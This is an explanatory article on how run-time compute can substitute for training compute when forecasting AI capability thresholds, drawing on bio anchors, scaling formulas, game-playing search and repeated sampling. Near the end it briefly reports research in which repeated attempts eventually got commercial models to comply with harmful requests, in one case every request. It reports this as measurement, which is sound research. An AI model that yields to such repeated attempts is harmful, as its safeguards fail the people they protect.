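# Training compute versus run-time compute in estimating when AI reaches a capability threshold

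## What is a training-compute requirement, and what does it assume about running the model?

An AI model uses computation at two separate times. Developers first train it, once, by running it over a large body of data and adjusting its parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour. People then run the finished model on questions or tasks, as often as they like. The unit for both is the FLOP, one basic arithmetic operation. Training compute is all the FLOP used to produce the model. Run-time compute, which much of the literature calls inference compute or test-time compute, is the FLOP the finished model uses on one task. These quantities are so large that they are easiest to compare in orders of magnitude (OOMs). One OOM is a factor of ten, and two are a factor of 100.

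Many forecasts of advanced AI are based on training compute alone. The forecaster picks a capability threshold, which is a level of performance on a stated set of tasks, such as doing a given job as well as a professional. The forecaster then estimates the training-compute requirement, which is the amount of training compute a model needs to reach that threshold, and when some developer will be able to afford it. But performance also depends on what the model does at run time. A chess program plays better with the same parameters when it looks further ahead, and a language model often gets more problems right when it reasons at length or makes several attempts. Two developers might therefore reach the same threshold with quite different amounts of training compute, and it is not obvious which amount is the requirement.

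### Why forecasters wanted one number

The best-known forecast of this kind is *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020) by Ajeya Cotra, then an analyst at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy. It estimates how much computation it would take to train a "transformative model" with the algorithms of 2020. Cotra's working definition of transformative AI (TAI) is AI that makes economic growth ten times faster, so that the world economy doubles in two and a half years instead of 25. A transformative model is a single trained model that would have this effect once people ran many copies of it.

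In a 2021 interview with the podcast host Daniel Filan, *Forecasting Transformative AI*, Cotra described a forecasting tradition from the 1990s associated with Marvin Minsky and Ray Kurzweil. Forecasters in this tradition estimated the computing power of the human brain and then predicted when a computer that powerful would cost $1,000 or $10,000. They tended to put human-level AI between 2010 and 2030. Cotra thought this was too early, because a computer that could run a brain is no use without the program, and someone has to pay to find that program. Cotra therefore added the cost of training to a method that had started from the cost of running a mind.

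Another reason Cotra preferred compute is that it can be counted, in FLOP. The more natural method, looking at what AI could do 50 years ago, 20 years ago and today and extending the line, requires a measure of capability, and people disagree widely about how far AI has come. Cotra told Filan that some people thought AI had automated 0.1% of jobs and would take a thousand years to automate the rest, while others thought vision, hearing and language were solved and only needed to be combined.

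Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, also argues in *Grokking Bioanchors*, its 2022 guide to the report, that compute was the actual bottleneck. Many of the designs behind modern AI were decades old and became competitive only when researchers had more compute. Karnofsky is more guarded in *Forecasting transformative AI*, a summary for lay readers. A developer also needs researchers, experiments and a way to give the model an enormous number of tries at the tasks that matter, and any of these might be harder to get than the compute.

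### From the brain to a training bill

Each of the report's six "biological anchors" is a different guess about what in biology the training of a transformative model resembles. The report gives most of its weight to the three neural-network anchors, whose calculations start from how much computation a brain performs as it runs.

The brain has roughly 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, and each fires about once a second. Cotra assumes one to ten FLOP per firing, a figure from a study by a colleague, Joe Carlsmith, and the resulting central estimate is 10^15 FLOP per second. Cotra then multiplies this by ten, mainly because engineered devices tend to be less efficient than evolved ones, to get 10^16 FLOP per subjective second for a transformative model. A subjective second is the time a model takes to process as much material as a person processes in one second, so a model that reads 3,000 words in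 one second of clock time goes through many subjective seconds in that time.

Cotra then estimates the number of parameters from the model's run-time compute. Typical neural networks perform between 1 and 100 FLOP per parameter in each forward pass (one run from input to output). Cotra expects 0.1 to 10 passes per second to be enough, because synapses fire at about that rate, people speak at about 2.5 words per second and read at about 4, and human reaction times are 100 to 250 milliseconds. Multiplying the two ranges gives 0.1 to 1,000 FLOP per parameter per second. A model that runs on 10^16 FLOP per subjective second would therefore have between 10^13 and 10^17 parameters. The report centres its estimate on 3 × 10^14, slightly below the number of synapses.

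Parameters in turn give the amount of training data, because larger models need more examples. What counts as one example is the most uncertain part of the whole report. A language model gets feedback on every word it predicts, while a model that learns to run a research project might wait months to find out whether it did well. Cotra's term for this waiting time is the effective horizon length. The formula is

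training FLOP = F × H × K × P^α

where F is the FLOP per subjective second, H is the horizon length in subjective seconds, P is the number of parameters, and K × P^α is the number of horizons the model must live through. Cotra's central value for the exponent α is about 0.8.

Cotra applies the formula to a small example, a model that can learn a new video game as fast as a person can. Such a model might be between a bee's brain and a mouse's brain in size, with F at 10^11 and P at 3 × 10^9. The horizon is one subjective hour, or 3,600 seconds, and K is 1,700. Training then takes about 6.5 × 10^10 horizons and about 2 × 10^25 FLOP. (The formula printed in the report uses 10^11 in place of the parameter count, but the printed answer is correct for 3 × 10^9.) For a model the size of a human brain and a horizon of half a minute, the same constants give about 2 × 10^32 FLOP. The report uses probability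 distributions rather than central values, and its median for short horizons is lower, at 10^31 FLOP.

| Anchor | Basis of the estimate | Median training FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | A brain's computation from birth to age 32, adjusted upwards | 10^28 | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | Brain-like running cost, median horizon 32 seconds | 10^31 | 20% |
| Genome | Brain-like running cost, as many parameters as the genome has bytes | 3 × 10^33 | 10% |
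| Neural network, medium horizon | Brain-like running cost, median horizon 8.8 hours | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | Brain-like running cost, median horizon one year | 10^38 | 15% |
| Evolution | All computation in animal brains since the first neurons | 10^41 | 10% |
| None of these | More than any anchor implies | – | 10% |

Cotra combines these into one weighted distribution over the training FLOP that a transformative model would have needed in 2020. The distribution is very wide (Cotra told Filan that it spans about 22 orders of magnitude), but its only variable is training FLOP.

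### Running cost goes in and does not come out

The neural-network chain takes the compute needed to run the model as an input. Cotra gives this input a probability distribution to reflect uncertainty about how big a model has to be. The formula doesn't let a developer choose to use less compute in training and more at run time.

In the formula, a model that takes more compute to run also takes more compute to train. F appears once directly and again through P, since a model that does more computation per second also has more parameters and so needs more data. Cotra notes that raising run-time compute by one order of magnitude raises training compute by about two (1.8 when α is 0.8). This is correct for changes in model size, but it doesn't tell us how much training compute we could save by holding performance fixed and letting a smaller model work for longer on each task.

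The anchors include an unstated run-time budget. The target Cotra described to Filan is a "virtual human" that does remote work about as well, cheaply and quickly as a human worker. At 10^16 FLOP per subjective second, an hour of work at a human pace takes about 4 × 10^19 FLOP. So a training requirement of 10^31 or 3 × 10^34 FLOP applies to a model that uses something like 4 × 10^19 FLOP for each human hour of work. The calculation doesn't cover a developer willing to pay for a hundred times as much thinking per task.

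Cotra makes a similar assumption when ruling out low values. The report gives essentially no probability to requirements below 10^23 FLOP, about what DeepMind had used to train its StarCraft-playing program, AlphaStar, and it discounts values up to 10^27 FLOP. Cotra reasons that if so little compute had been enough, some company would already have trained a transformative model, or at least made a great deal of money on the way. This is decent evidence about models as companies ran them in 2020, but weaker evidence about what the same models could have done with far more computation per task, because hardly anyone had built methods to test this.

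Cotra discussed run-time compute in a footnote, noting that researchers can often choose how many forward passes a model makes per second. The rate is therefore not a fixed property of the network, and the parameter estimate assumes "human speed". Cotra also observed that a program can do an enormous amount of computation with very few learned parameters, and gave the example of Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer whose evaluation function had some parameters tuned on master games. The genome anchor is an extreme case, with millions of FLOP per parameter at each step, compared with 1 to 100 for ordinary networks. Cotra doubted that researchers could quickly design such a model.

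People reach long-range decisions, such as whether to sell a company, through many short steps of reasoning that they could write down. In discussing horizon length, Cotra suggests that developers might train a model on the short steps only and then compose them "over and over again", in a long chain of deduction or a large tree search. This is a fair description of today's reasoning models, which are language models that learn by reinforcement to write long chains of thought before they answer. But Cotra then proposes training the model to imitate the output of the slow process directly (other authors call this distillation), as DeepMind had done with its game-playing program AlphaZero. The forecast therefore treats the extra thinking as a training technique, and as one of several reasons to expect a shorter horizon and give weight to 10^31 and 3 × 10^34 instead of 10^38. It has no separate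 entry for a model that keeps thinking slowly after training.

*What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 retrospective in the newsletter Astral Codex Ten, describes test-time compute as "a parameter Cotra wasn't measuring" and says it is probably too small to matter on a scale of so many orders of magnitude. It attributes most of the forecast's error to algorithmic progress, which Cotra had estimated at about 30% a year, while the later estimate was 200%. Treating test-time compute as negligible seems reasonable for a distribution 22 orders of magnitude wide, but less so for the narrower forecasts now in use, where an error of one or two orders of magnitude takes up more of the range.

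### The arithmetic for a language model

For language models the two costs have simple formulas. Let N be the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens, where a token is a word or a piece of a word. In a forward pass each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition, so processing or generating one token takes about 2N FLOP. Training needs a backward pass as well, which works out how to adjust each parameter, and as *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) sets out, it costs about twice as much as the forward pass. That makes 2N + 4N = 6N per training token, and hence the approximation that *Scaling Inference-Efficient Language Models* (2025) uses along with most of the field:

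training compute ≈ 6 × N × D

run-time compute for one token ≈ 2 × N

Mixture-of-experts models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, so for them N in both formulas has to be the number of active parameters. The formulas also leave out attention, the operation by which the model relates each token to the earlier ones. Attention takes more compute as the text gets longer, so the approximation gets worse for very long chains of thought.

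OpenAI's GPT-3, the largest well-known language model when Cotra wrote, had 175 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens. The formulas give 3 × 10^23 FLOP for training and about 3 × 10^11 for one forward pass. The smaller number is close to the square root of the larger, and this is not a coincidence. Suppose developers give every model the same number of training tokens per parameter, r, so that D = rN. Then training compute is 6rN², which grows with the square of N, while the cost of a forward pass grows with N itself. Solving for N gives

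cost of one forward pass ≈ √(2 / 3r) × √(training compute)

For GPT-3, r was about 1.7, which makes the factor in front of the square root about 0.6. The Chinchilla study of 2022 found that a fixed amount of training compute is best used with about 20 tokens per parameter, and r = 20 makes the factor about 0.18. In both cases, the square root of training compute is within an OOM of the compute needed to generate a token. If a developer uses 100 times as much training compute and keeps r constant, each token takes ten times as much compute to generate.

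The square-root rule becomes less accurate when developers move away from a constant r, as they have. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) gives the example of Meta's Llama 3 8B, which has 8 billion parameters and was trained on 15 trillion tokens, or about 1,875 per parameter. Its training took about 7 × 10^23 FLOP, more than twice GPT-3's, yet a forward pass takes only 1.6 × 10^10 FLOP, about a twentieth of GPT-3's. The square root of its training compute overestimates that figure by a factor of about 50. This error results from overtraining, in which a developer trains a smaller model on more data than would minimise training compute for its performance, so that the model takes less compute to run. The square-root rule therefore describes models whose developers minimised training compute, and one cannot infer a recent model's run-time compute from its training compute.

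The anchors fit the rule tolerably well, incidentally. The square of 10^16 is 10^32, which lies between the short-horizon and the medium-horizon medians.

### One task and a whole lifetime

A forward pass produces one token, and a task takes many tokens. If a model with N parameters writes T tokens in each of k attempts, the run-time compute is about 2 × N × T × k FLOP, plus the compute for reading the prompt. GPT-3 writing 1,000 tokens once would use about 3.5 × 10^14 FLOP, roughly a billionth of its training compute. A user could raise T and k until the task used a million times more compute, and the total would still be only about a thousandth of the training compute.

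Over its lifetime, a popular model uses more compute to run than to train. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* writes lifetime compute as training compute plus serving compute, which is proportional to the number of tokens the model ever produces. The total is about 6ND + 2NQ, where N is the number of parameters, D the number of training tokens, and Q the number of tokens produced. The two terms are equal when Q = 3D, which for GPT-3 is 900 billion tokens. A service with 100 million users who each draw 1,000 tokens a day would produce that many in nine days.

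People use "inference compute" for both the total compute used to serve a model over its lifetime and the compute used on each query, so the two are easy to confuse. *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal* (2024) deals with the lifetime total. It looks for the model size and data quantity that minimise the combined cost of training and serving at a given quality, and notes a practical difficulty, which is that developers must choose both before they know what demand will be. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026) points out that such analyses assume the model answers each query in a single pass. Drawing several samples per query changes the quality of the answer as well as the cost.

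Run-time compute per task is the relevant quantity for a capability threshold. For example, whether a model can find a flaw in a piece of software depends on how much compute it can use on that software, not on how many other customers it has. The total run-time compute over the model's lifetime matters for deployment, and also when the threshold includes a price limit. Cotra's virtual human has to work about as cheaply as a person, which limits the run-time compute it can use.

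### The iso-capability curve

An iso-capability curve shows every combination of training compute and run-time compute per task that just reaches a given capability threshold. It is drawn on a chart with training compute on the horizontal axis and run-time compute per task on the vertical axis, both in orders of magnitude. A harder threshold has a curve further up and to the right, and better algorithms move a curve down and to the left.

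The exchange rate is the number of orders of magnitude (OOMs) of run-time compute that replace one OOM of training compute at equal performance. It is the steepness of the curve, and it can vary along the curve. The span is the range, in OOMs, over which the exchange works at a rate someone would accept.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the threshold is to solve 70% of some set of engineering problems, and that three models just manage it.

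| Model | Training FLOP | Run-time FLOP per task | Total for a million tasks | Total for 10 billion tasks | Total for 10 trillion tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 10^26 | 10^14 | 10^26 | 10^26 | 10^27 |
| Medium | 10^25 | 10^15 | 10^25 | 2 × 10^25 | 10^28 |
| Small | 10^24 | 10^17 | 10^24 | 10^27 | 10^30 |

From the large model to the medium one, training compute falls by one OOM and run-time compute rises by one, so the exchange rate is 1. From the medium model to the small one, the rate is 2. Suppose also that a model trained with 10^23 FLOP never reaches 70%, however long it runs. If the worst acceptable rate is 2, the span is then two OOMs measured in training compute or three measured in run-time compute, so any stated span has to specify which is meant. The totals show that the best point on the curve depends on how many problems the model will be used to solve. A laboratory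 with a million problems should build the small model, and a company with ten trillion should build the large one.

Published comparisons often count tokens rather than FLOP, so the units need some care. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, compares models that differ tenfold in training compute but reach the same score on a set of hard science questions. The models with less training compute use about 14 times as many tokens. If the square-root rule held for them, each of those tokens would take about a third as much compute, and the ratio in FLOP would be under five.

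Whether a single training-compute requirement is enough depends on the shape of the curve relating training compute to run-time compute. If the curve is vertical, a model needs the same training compute to reach the threshold however much run-time compute it uses, and Cotra's distribution over training compute alone describes the situation completely.

If the training requirement falls as run-time compute rises, every training figure holds only for a particular run-time budget. In the invented example, the requirement is 10^26 FLOP for a developer who can use 10^14 FLOP per task, and 10^24 FLOP for one who can use 10^17. A forecaster who quotes only one of these figures has assumed a run-time budget, perhaps without noticing, and will predict too late a date for any developer willing to use more compute per task.

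The vertical arm of an L-shaped curve marks the minimum training compute, below which no amount of run-time compute helps. The horizontal arm marks the minimum run-time compute, since any model, however well trained, must still read the problem and write out an answer. If the corner between the arms is sharp, neither kind of compute can substitute for the other, and the single training requirement is the position of the vertical arm. If the corner is rounded, developers can trade some of one for the other along the bend, and a forecaster could misjudge the requirement badly. Someone who studied only models that answer at once, far out along the horizontal arm, would find that they need a great deal of training to pass and would take that amount for the requirement, when the minimum was several orders of magnitude lower.

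## What did board-game programs show about replacing training with search?

Board games are well suited to studying the trade-off between training and run-time compute because matches between programs measure strength precisely, and researchers can change how much a finished program searches on each move without retraining it. Deep Blue used nearly all its compute at run time. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* puts its search at over a hundred million chess positions per second, with hand-written rules to discard bad lines. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero, from 2017, search far fewer positions and use a trained neural network to choose them, so their strength depends on both training and run-time compute.

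### How such a program picks a move

*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, introduced AlphaGo Zero, which has a single network. Given a board position, the network outputs a probability for each legal move, in effect a guess about which moves are worth considering, and a value that estimates how likely the player to move is to win. The program could play the most probable move without searching, but it instead uses Monte Carlo tree search to build a tree of possible continuations, running the network once on each position it adds.

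For each move in the tree, the program stores the probability P that the network gives it, the number of times N that the search has tried it, and the average value Q of the positions the search has reached through it. The search then repeats three steps.

1. Starting from the current position, the program follows the move with the highest Q + U, where U is proportional to P / (1 + N). It does the same at the next position, and so on, until it reaches a position that is new to the tree.
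2. The network evaluates the new position, which gives a value and a probability for each move from there.
3. The program adds one to N for every move along the path and updates each Q with the new value.

Suppose U is exactly P / (1 + N). A move with P = 0.6 that the search has tried nine times, with an average value of 0.1, scores 0.1 + 0.06 = 0.16. An untried move with P = 0.2 scores 0.2, so the program looks at the untried move next. When the search ends, the program favours the moves it has tried most often. In training, AlphaGo Zero ran 1,600 of these rounds per move, which took about 0.4 seconds. The network learned to predict the results of these searches.

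Each round adds one position, or node, and uses one forward pass. Run-time compute per move is therefore roughly the number of nodes multiplied by the compute for one forward pass, and researchers can adjust it by changing the number of nodes. With a single node, the program evaluates only the current position and plays the network's top-ranked move.

### The Hex experiment

*Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) provides the clearest measurement of the trade-off between training and search. It uses Hex, a game in which two players take turns placing pieces on a diamond-shaped board and the first to connect their own two sides wins. Jones chose Hex because its rules are simple enough to run very fast and because a larger board makes the game harder without otherwise changing it.

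Jones trained about 200 AlphaZero-type models on boards from 3×3 to 9×9, with networks ranging from one layer of one neuron to eight layers of 1,024. Saving copies of each model during training gave 2,800 snapshots with different amounts of training behind them. The snapshots played one another 1,024 times per pairing, about 700 million games in all, and the results gave each an Elo rating. This is the scale on which chess players are rated, and the difference between two ratings predicts how often one player beats the other. (A lead of 200 points means winning about 75% of the time.)

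Elo ratings are only relative, so Jones fixed the scale by giving a rating of zero to MoHex, an older program that plays perfectly on boards up to 9×9. Every other rating then measures distance from perfect play, though the scale is slightly less exact at the top. *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance* (2022) re-examined four of Jones's agents and found that three won 92% of their games as black against MoHex and the fourth won 77%. A perfect Hex player never loses as black, so these agents were very good but not perfect.

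Jones first held the search at 64 nodes per move and varied only the training. Between random and perfect play, each tenfold increase in training compute added about 500 Elo points. Each step up in board size multiplied the training compute needed for perfect play by seven.

Jones then tested the 9×9 snapshots with searches of 1 to 512 nodes. Each snapshot got stronger as its search grew, then levelled off. Jones found that, for equal strength, ten times more training compute cut the run-time compute needed by a factor of about 15, until the search was down to a single node. Since 15 is about 10^1.2, the exchange rate is about 1.2.

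The table's example is a program rated 500 points below perfect play, which wins about one game in twenty against a perfect opponent. Jones's fitted line for the 9×9 board implies that reaching this rating with a 64-node search takes about 1.7 × 10^15 training FLOP. The table applies the exchange rate to that figure. For simplicity, it assumes the same network throughout, with two layers of 512 neurons and, by Jones's count, 500,000 FLOP per forward pass.

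| Nodes searched per move | Run-time FLOP per move | Training FLOP needed |
|---|---|---|
| 512 | 2.6 × 10^8 | 2.9 × 10^14 |
| 64 | 3.2 × 10^7 | 1.7 × 10^15 |
| 4 | 2 × 10^6 | 1.8 × 10^16 |
| 1 | 5 × 10^5 | 5.9 × 10^16 |

The training compute needed to reach the same strength varies by a factor of 200, depending on how long the program may search. In the previous section's terms, the iso-capability curve is a straight slope that ends in a horizontal floor at one node, with no vertical arm in the range Jones measured.

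The saving doesn't last if people use the program enough. Going from 64 nodes to 512 saves about 1.4 × 10^15 FLOP in training but adds about 2.2 × 10^8 FLOP to every move, so the extra search uses up the saving after about six million moves, or at least 150,000 games.

*Broken Neural Scaling Laws* (2022) later fitted a curve to the rating of one of Jones's smaller networks as a function of the number of search nodes, and accurately extrapolated it to larger searches. The gains from search in Hex are thus regular enough to forecast, although this analysis reuses Jones's data.

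### Why a little search can stand in for a lot of training

In the table, about 2 × 10^8 extra FLOP per move replaces more than 10^15 FLOP of training. Jones had expected run-time compute to be worth much less than training compute, and was surprised at how easily one could replace the other. Jones's explanation is that a search has to find a good move in only one position, while training has to prepare the network for every position it might meet.

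Training an AlphaZero-type program largely consists of running the same kind of search that it uses during play, in a vast number of positions, and storing the results in the network. In *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, Neumann and Gros (2022) counted about 2,000 forward passes for each backward pass in their AlphaZero training, so nearly all the training compute went into playing games, with a tree search at every move. *AlphaZero-Inspired Game Learning* (2022) added tree search only at play time, to agents that had trained without it, and one Othello agent took 1.8 hours to train. The paper estimated that using the search during training as well would have taken from about 100 days to many years on the same hardware, depending on the game.

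Neumann and Gros (2024) give more detailed support in *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law*. They found that AlphaZero networks learn positions in order of frequency, starting with the most common. In Connect Four, the most common positions are those near the start of the game, which are also the hardest to solve by search because so many continuations branch out from them. The networks evaluated these positions most accurately and rarer ones less accurately, although a conventional solver needed far less time on the rarer ones. Training and search are therefore partly complementary, since training covers the common, difficult positions and search needs little compute on the positions that training covers less well.

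Training on every position can even weaken a program. In Checkers and Oware, an African board game in which players capture seeds, games tend to converge on a small set of nearly empty boards, so trivial endgames are common in the training data. Beyond a certain size, larger networks played worse. In Oware, Neumann and Gros observed that the largest networks got better at endgames, which even an unguided search could have solved, and worse at openings.

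Jones's explanation is incomplete. It accounts for why training takes far more compute than a single search, but it would fit an exchange rate of 0.5 or 3 as well as 1.2. It also makes search sound more independent of training than it is. *Brick Tic-Tac-Toe* (2022) trained AlphaZero on one variant of a small game and tested it on another, in which the first player can always win. Moving first on the unfamiliar variant, AlphaZero lost every game against an exhaustive search, whether it used no tree search, 100 steps or 1,000. A tree search with 1,000 steps and no network won 9% of its games against the same opponent. The network had learned the wrong things for the new variant, so using it to guide the search gave worse results than searching without it.

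### Other games, other rates

No later study has repeated Jones's measurement of the exchange rate in another game, but Neumann and Gros's 2022 experiments suggest that it would come out differently. They trained agents on Connect Four and on Pentago, in which players try to line up five pieces on a board whose quarters rotate. They express ratings as a playing strength γ, where

Elo = 400 × log10(γ)

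In both games, γ grew as training compute to the power 0.55, or 220 Elo points per OOM. The same formula gives a power of about 1.3, or 500 points per OOM, for Jones's Hex data. Neumann and Gros did not know why the two results differ so much. They mention that the games were different and that they varied only the width of their networks, while Jones also varied depth. They had also deliberately left most settings untuned.

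If 1.2 OOMs of search are worth as much as one OOM of training in Hex, one OOM of search is worth about 425 points. If search were worth that much in Connect Four, one OOM of training there would replace only about half an OOM of search. This is a guess, since nobody measured the value of search in Connect Four, but it's a good reason not to treat 1.2 as a constant, even for small board games.

The same experiments show that playing strength depends on network size as well as the number of nodes searched. Neumann and Gros played fully trained Connect Four agents of different sizes against each other at equal run-time compute, which gave the smallest networks up to a hundred times as many search steps as the largest. The larger networks still tended to win, until they were so large that too few search steps remained. Part of any run-time budget is therefore better used on a bigger network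 than on a longer search, and a bigger network also takes more training. Neumann and Gros add that AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero may have had networks up to a hundred times smaller than was best for their training compute, although a small network leaves more search steps within a time limit.

After training AlphaGo Zero for 40 days, Silver and colleagues tested it with and without search in a tournament that allowed five seconds per move. The version without search played the network's most probable move.

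| Go program | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero with search | 5,185 |
| AlphaGo Master, which beat top professionals 60–0 online | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Lee, which beat Lee Sedol in 2016 | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Fan, which beat the European champion in 2015 | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Zero's network alone | 3,055 |

Search was worth 2,130 points. At that distance the network alone would win about one game in 200,000 against the full program.

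Noam Brown, a researcher best known for building champion poker programs, estimated in the Stanford lecture *Strategic Games* that the network would have needed about 100,000 times more training to play that well without search. His rule of thumb is that gaining 120 Elo points takes either a doubling of model size and training or a doubling of search, so a gap of about 2,000 points is about 17 doublings.

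This estimate depends heavily on the slope. With the 500 points per OOM that Jones found in Hex, the gap would be 4.3 OOMs, or a factor of about 20,000. With the 220 points that Neumann and Gros found, it would be nearly ten OOMs, a factor of several billion. Brown's rule also runs model size and training together, and if both have to double each time, training compute quadruples. The 2,130 points are a solid measurement. Their value in training compute is not, because it extends a straight line far beyond anything the researchers trained. (Chess networks have since played at a high level without any search, so such networks are at least possible in some games.)

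### Poker

In poker the players can't see each other's cards, and for years researchers made little use of search. Instead, a program worked out its whole strategy in advance. Because the full game is too large for that, the researchers grouped similar hands into "buckets" and computed one strategy for each bucket. The number of buckets was the equivalent of model size. Brown told the Stanford audience that these programs sometimes trained for two months on thousands of processors and then played almost instantly from a lookup table, while their human opponents stopped to think about difficult hands.

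Brown found that adding search to such a program reduced its exploitability, the amount it would lose to the opponent best able to beat it, about sevenfold. Making the model 100 times bigger only halved exploitability, so Brown calculated that matching the effect of search would take a model 100,000 times bigger. *RL for LLMs* (Brown, 2026), a later set of Stanford slides, cites *Safe and Nested Subgame Solving for Imperfect-Information Games* (Brown and Sandholm, 2017) as the source of this chart. That paper tested search in three smaller versions of Texas hold'em. The figures below show exploitability in thousandths of a big blind (a standard compulsory bet) per hand, with the best search method for 200 buckets.

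| Game | 200 buckets, no search | Most buckets, no search | 200 buckets, with search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turn hold'em | 685 | 346 (20,000 buckets) | 113 |
| Large flop hold'em | 284 | 41 (30,000 buckets) | 49 |
| Small flop hold'em | 89 | 9.1 (30,000 buckets) | 9.6 |

Brown's factor of 100,000 is probably too high for turn hold'em, although it fits a simple extrapolation from the results. Using 100 times more buckets halved exploitability, while search cut it by a factor of six. If every further hundredfold increase also halved exploitability, matching search would take about 100,000 times more buckets. Starting from 200 buckets, that would be 20 million, and the game has only about 55 million distinct situations for each sequence of bets. A program with a bucket for every situation would lose nothing through grouping, so exploitability must start to fall faster than this trend before the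 number of buckets reaches 55 million, and matching search would probably take fewer than 20 million.

The estimates for the two flop games don't rely on extrapolation. Search with 200 buckets did about as well as 30,000 buckets without search, so adding search was worth about a 150-fold increase in buckets, or slightly less in the larger game. That is a very large effect for one change, but it is nearly three orders of magnitude smaller than the number people usually quote. None of these figures is an exchange rate between training and run-time compute, because Brown and Sandholm compare numbers of buckets, not FLOP.

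Claudico, a Carnegie Mellon poker program, lost to four top professionals in 2015. Its successor, Libratus, beat four top professionals over 120,000 hands in 2017. As Brown and Sandholm describe in *Superhuman AI for heads-up no-limit poker*, Libratus had a precomputed strategy that was detailed for the early betting rounds but approximate for the later ones. During play, it computed a new strategy for the later part of each hand.

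Libratus could search only in the second half of a hand, because it always searched to the end of the game. Precomputing its strategy for the first half took millions of processor-core hours. *Depth-Limited Solving for Imperfect-Information Games* (Brown, Sandholm and Amos, 2018) introduced a way to stop the search early. The resulting program, which used a four-core processor and 16 GB of memory, beat two earlier champion programs. The six-player program Pluribus, which used the same idea in 2019, cost under $150 to train and ran on 28 processor cores. These programs improved the trade-off between training and run-time compute, as Brown acknowledged when he called Pluribus an algorithmic improvement, so one can't attribute all of the fall in training compute to extra run-time compute.

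Brown gave several reasons why poker researchers had neglected search for so long. Search made experiments slow and expensive, the annual competition between poker programs limited run-time resources, and most people expected a gain of perhaps tenfold. Cotra's case against low training requirements relied on companies noticing what their models could do. Poker researchers overlooked most of what their programs could do, even though they competed every year.

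### How far the result carries

A Hex program has the exact rules, so it can simulate thousands of continuations with very little compute, and the resulting positions exactly match those on a real board. If the game is also small enough, the program needs no training. The exhaustive search in *Brick Tic-Tac-Toe* had none and won every game in which it moved first. A program that negotiates a contract or plans a laboratory experiment can only estimate what each step would lead to, and its estimates get worse the further ahead it looks.

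Every practice game of Hex also ends in a clear win or loss, so the network's value output is trained on correct answers, and the search has a sound basis for choosing between lines of play. Few professional tasks have such definite outcomes, and a search that maximises an unreliable score can end up choosing the options whose scores are most wrong.

Even among games, researchers have had to redesign search to suit different rules. Brown and colleagues explain the problem in poker using a version of rock-paper-scissors in which any round involving scissors counts double. The best strategy is to play rock 40% of the time, paper 40% and scissors 20%. If a Go-style search looked one move ahead and assumed that the opponent plays this mix, it would value all three moves at zero, so it could not identify the right mix. The researchers' remedy is to let the imagined opponent choose among several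 strategies at the point where the search stops.

Jones's experiments were also small. The largest training runs used about 10^17 FLOP, roughly a three-millionth of GPT-3's, and Jones cautioned that the smooth results might be peculiar to Hex and its simple rules. Each search node took little compute. If each node required a model of GPT-3's size to write 100 tokens, a 512-node search would take about 2 × 10^16 FLOP, more than Jones's fit gives for training a perfect 9×9 player. Researchers who use tree search with language models therefore work with tiny trees. *ExACT* (2024) applied tree search to tasks in which a model carries out a series of actions, with between 2 and 15 nodes per tree. At 15 nodes the success rate was 66% higher, in relative terms, than that of a standard agent without search. This is a large gain, but the tree sizes tested spanned less than one OOM.

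In Imbue's podcast interview *Noam Brown, FAIR* (February 2023), Brown described the methods that had worked in poker and Go as "relatively domain specific". Language models were growing more expensive to train, while the compute they used on each answer stayed fixed. Brown thought that a general way of using more compute on each answer could bring huge gains.

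## How far can many attempts carry a smaller language model?

The simplest general method is repeated sampling, in which a developer collects k independent answers to the same question from a language model and submits one of them. The answers usually differ because the model draws each token at random from the probabilities it has computed.

A model that makes many attempts at a problem solves it only if at least one answer is right and a verifier picks it out. The verifier might be a test suite, a proof checker, a trained scoring model or a vote. Coverage, or pass@k, is the share of problems for which at least one of k answers is right, so it equals the accuracy the model would have with a perfect verifier.

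### How coverage grows

If a model has a chance p of solving a problem on each try, then

coverage after k tries = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Suppose p is 1% and k is 100. The chance that every try fails is 0.99^100, or about 37%, so coverage is 63%. Reaching 95% coverage takes about 300 tries, and 99% takes about 460. When p is small, coverage depends almost entirely on p times k, so a model that is ten times less likely to solve the problem needs about ten times as many tries for the same coverage.

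A benchmark mixes easy and hard problems, so putting the average p into the formula overstates coverage. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) gives the example of Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which is right 27% of the time on average across 128 competition maths problems. If all the problems were equally hard, ten tries would give 96% coverage. Actual coverage is 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the problems.

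Suppose a model attempts 100 problems in four equal groups, with success chances of 10%, 1%, 0.1% and 0.01% per try. Each problem's chance of remaining unsolved falls exponentially with the number of tries, but by the time the model has solved nearly all of one group, it has only begun to solve the next. Across the whole set, it solves an average of 3% of problems after one try each, 19% after 10, 43% after 100, 68% after 1,000 and 91% after 10,000. Beyond 10 tries, each tenfold increase adds roughly 25 percentage points.

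Earlier researchers had found that the negative logarithm of coverage often falls as a power law, k^−b, where k is the number of attempts. When coverage is high, this quantity is close to the share of problems still unsolved. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) proved in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* that the power law holds when the density of problems with success chance p behaves like p^(b−1) near zero and, under mild assumptions, only then. For example, if success chances are spread evenly between 0 and 1, then b = 1 and the unsolved share is exactly 1/(k + 1), which is 10% after nine attempts and 1% after 99.

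Real data fit this account well. Schaeffer and colleagues looked at maths problems and at repeated attempts to make commercial models comply with 159 harmful requests. In both cases, individual problems or requests followed the exponential, while the average followed a power law. The exception was one model for which attackers succeeded on every request within their budget of attempts. There was no group of very hard requests to slow the average, so its curve rose faster than a power law.

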